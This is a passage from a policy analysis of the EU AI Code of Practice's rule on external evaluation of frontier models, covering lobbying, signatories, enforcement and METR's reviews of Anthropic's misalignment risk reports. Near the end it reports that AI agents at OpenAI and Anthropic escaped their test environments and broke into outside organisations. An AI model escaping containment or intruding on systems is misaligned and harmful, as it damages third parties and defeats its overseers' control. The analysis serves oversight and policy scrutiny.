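Benifei's public statements that month were more positive. He told Andrews that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had won enough concessions to have "no excuse not to uphold the Code". He and his co-chair, Michael McNamara, called the text a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). The evidence that MEPs wanted a mandate therefore consists of a press report of the working group's request in December 2024. Their later campaign was mainly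 about the list of risks and public transparency.

### The complaint about access to the drafters

The MEPs' question about who had seen the final draft was part of a wider complaint. In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving large technology companies structural advantages. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with participants and on companies' lobbying papers. Nearly half of the companies reportedly invited to the chairs' workshops for providers were American. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to the groups' sources, never received the minutes. In their own meetings, they submitted questions in advance and voted on them online, but could not unmute themselves to speak. One participant recalled that when civil society finally got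 its own workshop, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

The groups also found that the consultants supporting the AI Office had commercial ties to model providers. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. These ties are weaker evidence because sources described the consultants' work as organising meetings and summarising comments. A professor of public management told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

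Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to providers. In a private meeting with the Commission in January, Google had made the opposite complaint, that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but that is little evidence of who had the drafters' attention. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) renewed the charge of favouritism in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, writing that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Some civil society groups, however, praised the process as inclusive and objected more to its speed and technical difficulty,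 according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

The evidence of unequal access is strong, but there is no strong evidence that it weakened the rule on outside evaluation. A Corporate Europe Observatory report showed that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that discrimination become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. But the same draft made outside assessment the default, against the companies' wishes. One of the report's sources, at an AI governance nonprofit, said the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

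### Verdicts on the final rule

Most groups that commented on the final rule were pleased to have it. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed external evaluation of "some" models, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* treated the requirement as an answer to longstanding concerns. Soder was more reserved. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) said only that providers must conduct external evaluations "under specific circumstances". The final rule included the default she had argued for in March, but also an exemption she had not wanted.

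Torchio and Goodger saw the exemption for similarly safe models as the rule's main loophole. They thought it might matter less than it appears to, because companies want each new release to stand out and a model that stands out is unlikely to qualify. Outside evaluation could then become the norm in practice. This reasoning is plausible for flagship models but less reassuring for frequent small updates, which providers have a strong incentive to describe as minor.

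Torchio and Goodger objected more strongly to the timing of Model Reports. Because full reports are due only at release, regulators may discover a dangerous capability after the public already has it. They asked for interim reports before deployment and for the drafters to restore the whistleblower protections they had removed. They still judged the Code as a whole "an acceptable compromise".

Both papers also raised doubts about whether the AI Office had enough staff for its role. Soder and Prović named its technical capacity as the first challenge ahead, and Torchio and Goodger urged it to recruit more technical experts, noting that the UK AI Security Institute had 250 employees. The exemptions make the need for staff more urgent, because only the AI Office can overrule a provider that wrongly claims one.

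## Who signed, who refused, and how the rule has worked since

Google and Microsoft lobbied against requiring outside evaluation in early 2025, and that summer both signed a Code that makes it the default. Meta refused to sign. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rule on outside evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

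### The decisions of summer 2025

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that Meta would not sign it. He objected to "legal uncertainties for model developers" and to measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reported. He also thought the Code could slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. CCIA Europe and eco had made the same complaint about scope, citing outside evaluation as an example. But Kaplan did not say which measures he meant, and may have been thinking of the copyright chapter.

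OpenAI had said a week earlier that it would sign, and Anthropic soon said the same, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in the region. Mistral signed even though it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters, "I think it's likely we will sign," but said he wanted to read the documents first, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

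Google's Kent Walker, who in February had called the Code a step in the wrong direction, said in a 30 July blog post that the company would sign. He still worried about measures that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. He did not mention outside evaluators, though providers had raised both concerns about them. xAI's reservations were about the chapters it did not sign, especially the one on copyright.

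None of these reasons is explicitly about outside evaluation. Google's German subsidiary had filed the joint paper that called deep access to models "a red line", yet Google signed a Code that provides for such access in some cases. Either the final text's exemptions and confidentiality terms satisfied the company, or the red line had been a bargaining position.

De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta has since accepted a different EU code, on the labelling of AI-generated content. That code does not cover testing models for systemic risk, though the two are easily confused.

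### What refusal changes

Meta remains subject to Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market, and has to show compliance by means other than the Code. The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code.

Signatories may also withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that cannot accept the external evaluation rule can therefore leave. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text.

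A company that doesn't sign the Code may still face external evaluation. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report published in October 2026, the AI Office calls the involvement of external evaluators "a key element" in assessing and mitigating systemic risks, "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b).

That paragraph of the Act does not mention external evaluators, so the AI Office appears to treat outside evaluation as part of the legal duty, with the Code only supplying the details. If it keeps that view, Meta gains little on this point by not signing the Code. But Meta could cite Recital 114 in reply, and a passage in a workshop report is a weak basis for a legal obligation.

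### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission relied on cooperation until 2 August 2026, when it gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that Virkkunen had said earlier in the year that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales.

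According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August sets out how providers must give the Commission access to a model for its own evaluations and how the Commission appoints independent experts to help. The Commission can therefore have a model tested externally even when the provider has claimed an exemption.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen would not tell Euractiv which companies had received requests (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring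 how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). External evaluation was thus among the first subjects on which the AI Office used its new powers. Virkkunen had also said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which leaves open whether Meta received one.

The AI Office has also begun to address a gap in the Code, which bans financial dependence but doesn't say when a fee creates it. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission reported that participants responded well on the whole, but raised some concerns and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office describes its views as provisional, but a published score would make it harder for a provider to defend using a weak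 or friendly evaluator.

The Signatory Taskforce is where the AI Office and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed the related idea of using information about models' real-world behaviour to complement pre-release evaluations, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### The supply of evaluators

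Microsoft had argued that there were few competent outside assessors. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for its July workshop and experts from 19 took part, so at least some outside expertise exists. These organisations were not necessarily all ready to test a frontier model, because the Commission, in its *Call for participants* (2026), also accepted applicants for their work on AI governance, such as prominent white papers. The Code also needs expertise in four quite different risks, and an organisation that can test for cyber offence may know nothing about pathogens.

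METR's record also suggests a shortage of independent evaluators. The small nonprofit tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, ran a pilot assessment at four large developers in early 2026 and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments that year. Developers would probably spread these jobs more widely if there were many comparable organisations, though they may simply value METR's work. Tech Policy Press also described philanthropic funding for independent assessments as unpredictable and too small to support a field of the necessary size.

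The regulator has limited staff too. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported.

The public does not know how often signatories use the exemptions, because signatories justify them only in their Model Reports. The large signatories can clearly find outside evaluators for some risks, but only they and the AI Office can say whether they find one for every risk and every new model.

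### Access before and after release

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable. They also criticized the Code for requiring "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The final text does give examples, but it lets the provider decide which a given test needs. Another paper from that month, *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that even the best third-party assessments lacked features common in older industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information.

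Access has improved in some cases. METR had complained that it could not see o3's internal reasoning, but OpenAI let it read GPT-5's reasoning before releasing that model in August 2025. Anthropic later gave METR much broader access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

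Anthropic's arrangement weakens the providers' claim that deep access was impossible. But it does not show that every provider could offer such access to any evaluator that met the Code's criteria, because Anthropic picked an organisation it already knew and limited the arrangement to six people.

Meta refused to sign but has still accepted some outside scrutiny. Along with three signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might start operating without permission. Except where the report says so, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The pilot concerned internal use of AI, so it does not replace testing new models for biological or cyber risks before public release.

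DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, like Meta, have not signed the Code. The Future of Life Institute (2025) included all four when it compared eight developers' outside testing with the Code's provisions, but for these four the provisions were at most a benchmark.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the best public evidence on whether outsiders reach different conclusions from a provider. One section of the report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The section also includes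 a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of this assessment.

METR's review was more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

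The disagreement matters for judging the next model. If safeguards keep the risk low, the same safeguards may be enough for a more capable model, but if limited capability keeps it low, the reassurance will no longer hold as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They did not yet have the access that Anthropic announced on 15 October, so they could not check the company's account against its systems or logs. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

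METR assessed a written argument about models that already existed in July and did not test a model itself, so its review was also not an external evaluation under the Code. Because the review judged the overall risk, it came closer to what Soder and Oueslati had wanted from outside assessment.

METR had much better access for two further publications on 5 November, both about AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A second opinion is most useful here, because a provider that sets such a threshold has an interest in finding that it has not crossed it.

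But readers cannot check much of that opinion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

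Redaction did much to protect trade secrets here, but it meant the public had to trust METR. A regulator who could see the unredacted evidence would not have this problem.

There is less evidence that outside findings change what a provider does. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines that review anticipated. This suggests that the exchange affected a document, but a release delayed or restricted because of outside findings would be stronger evidence. Reviews published in October and November came too late to influence decisions Anthropic had made by July. The AI Office may know of delayed or restricted releases from signatories' Model Reports.

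### Incidents during testing

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who cited Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

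Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The models in these incidents caused harm while still being tested, so an outside evaluator who arrives shortly before release may be too late to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act may not cover it either, because the Act exempts research and some lawyers think the exemption includes such testing. Stanciuc also reports the opposite view from people familiar with the matter, who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

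The incidents also partly support the providers' security concerns. Anyone who tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks has to contain the model, and these cases show that even well-resourced developers can fail to do so. An outside evaluator running similar tests on its own computers would need containment at least as good as the developer's. That is a reason to run the riskiest tests on the provider's systems and to check those systems first.

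The AI Office is now considering an arrangement that would bring outsiders in earlier. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited proposals on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents over an extended period. That access could include monitoring systems, incident records and models the provider uses only internally. The AI Office plans to hold a workshop in January 2027 to discuss who would qualify, on what grounds a provider could redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators should rotate or observe cooling-off periods to stay independent.
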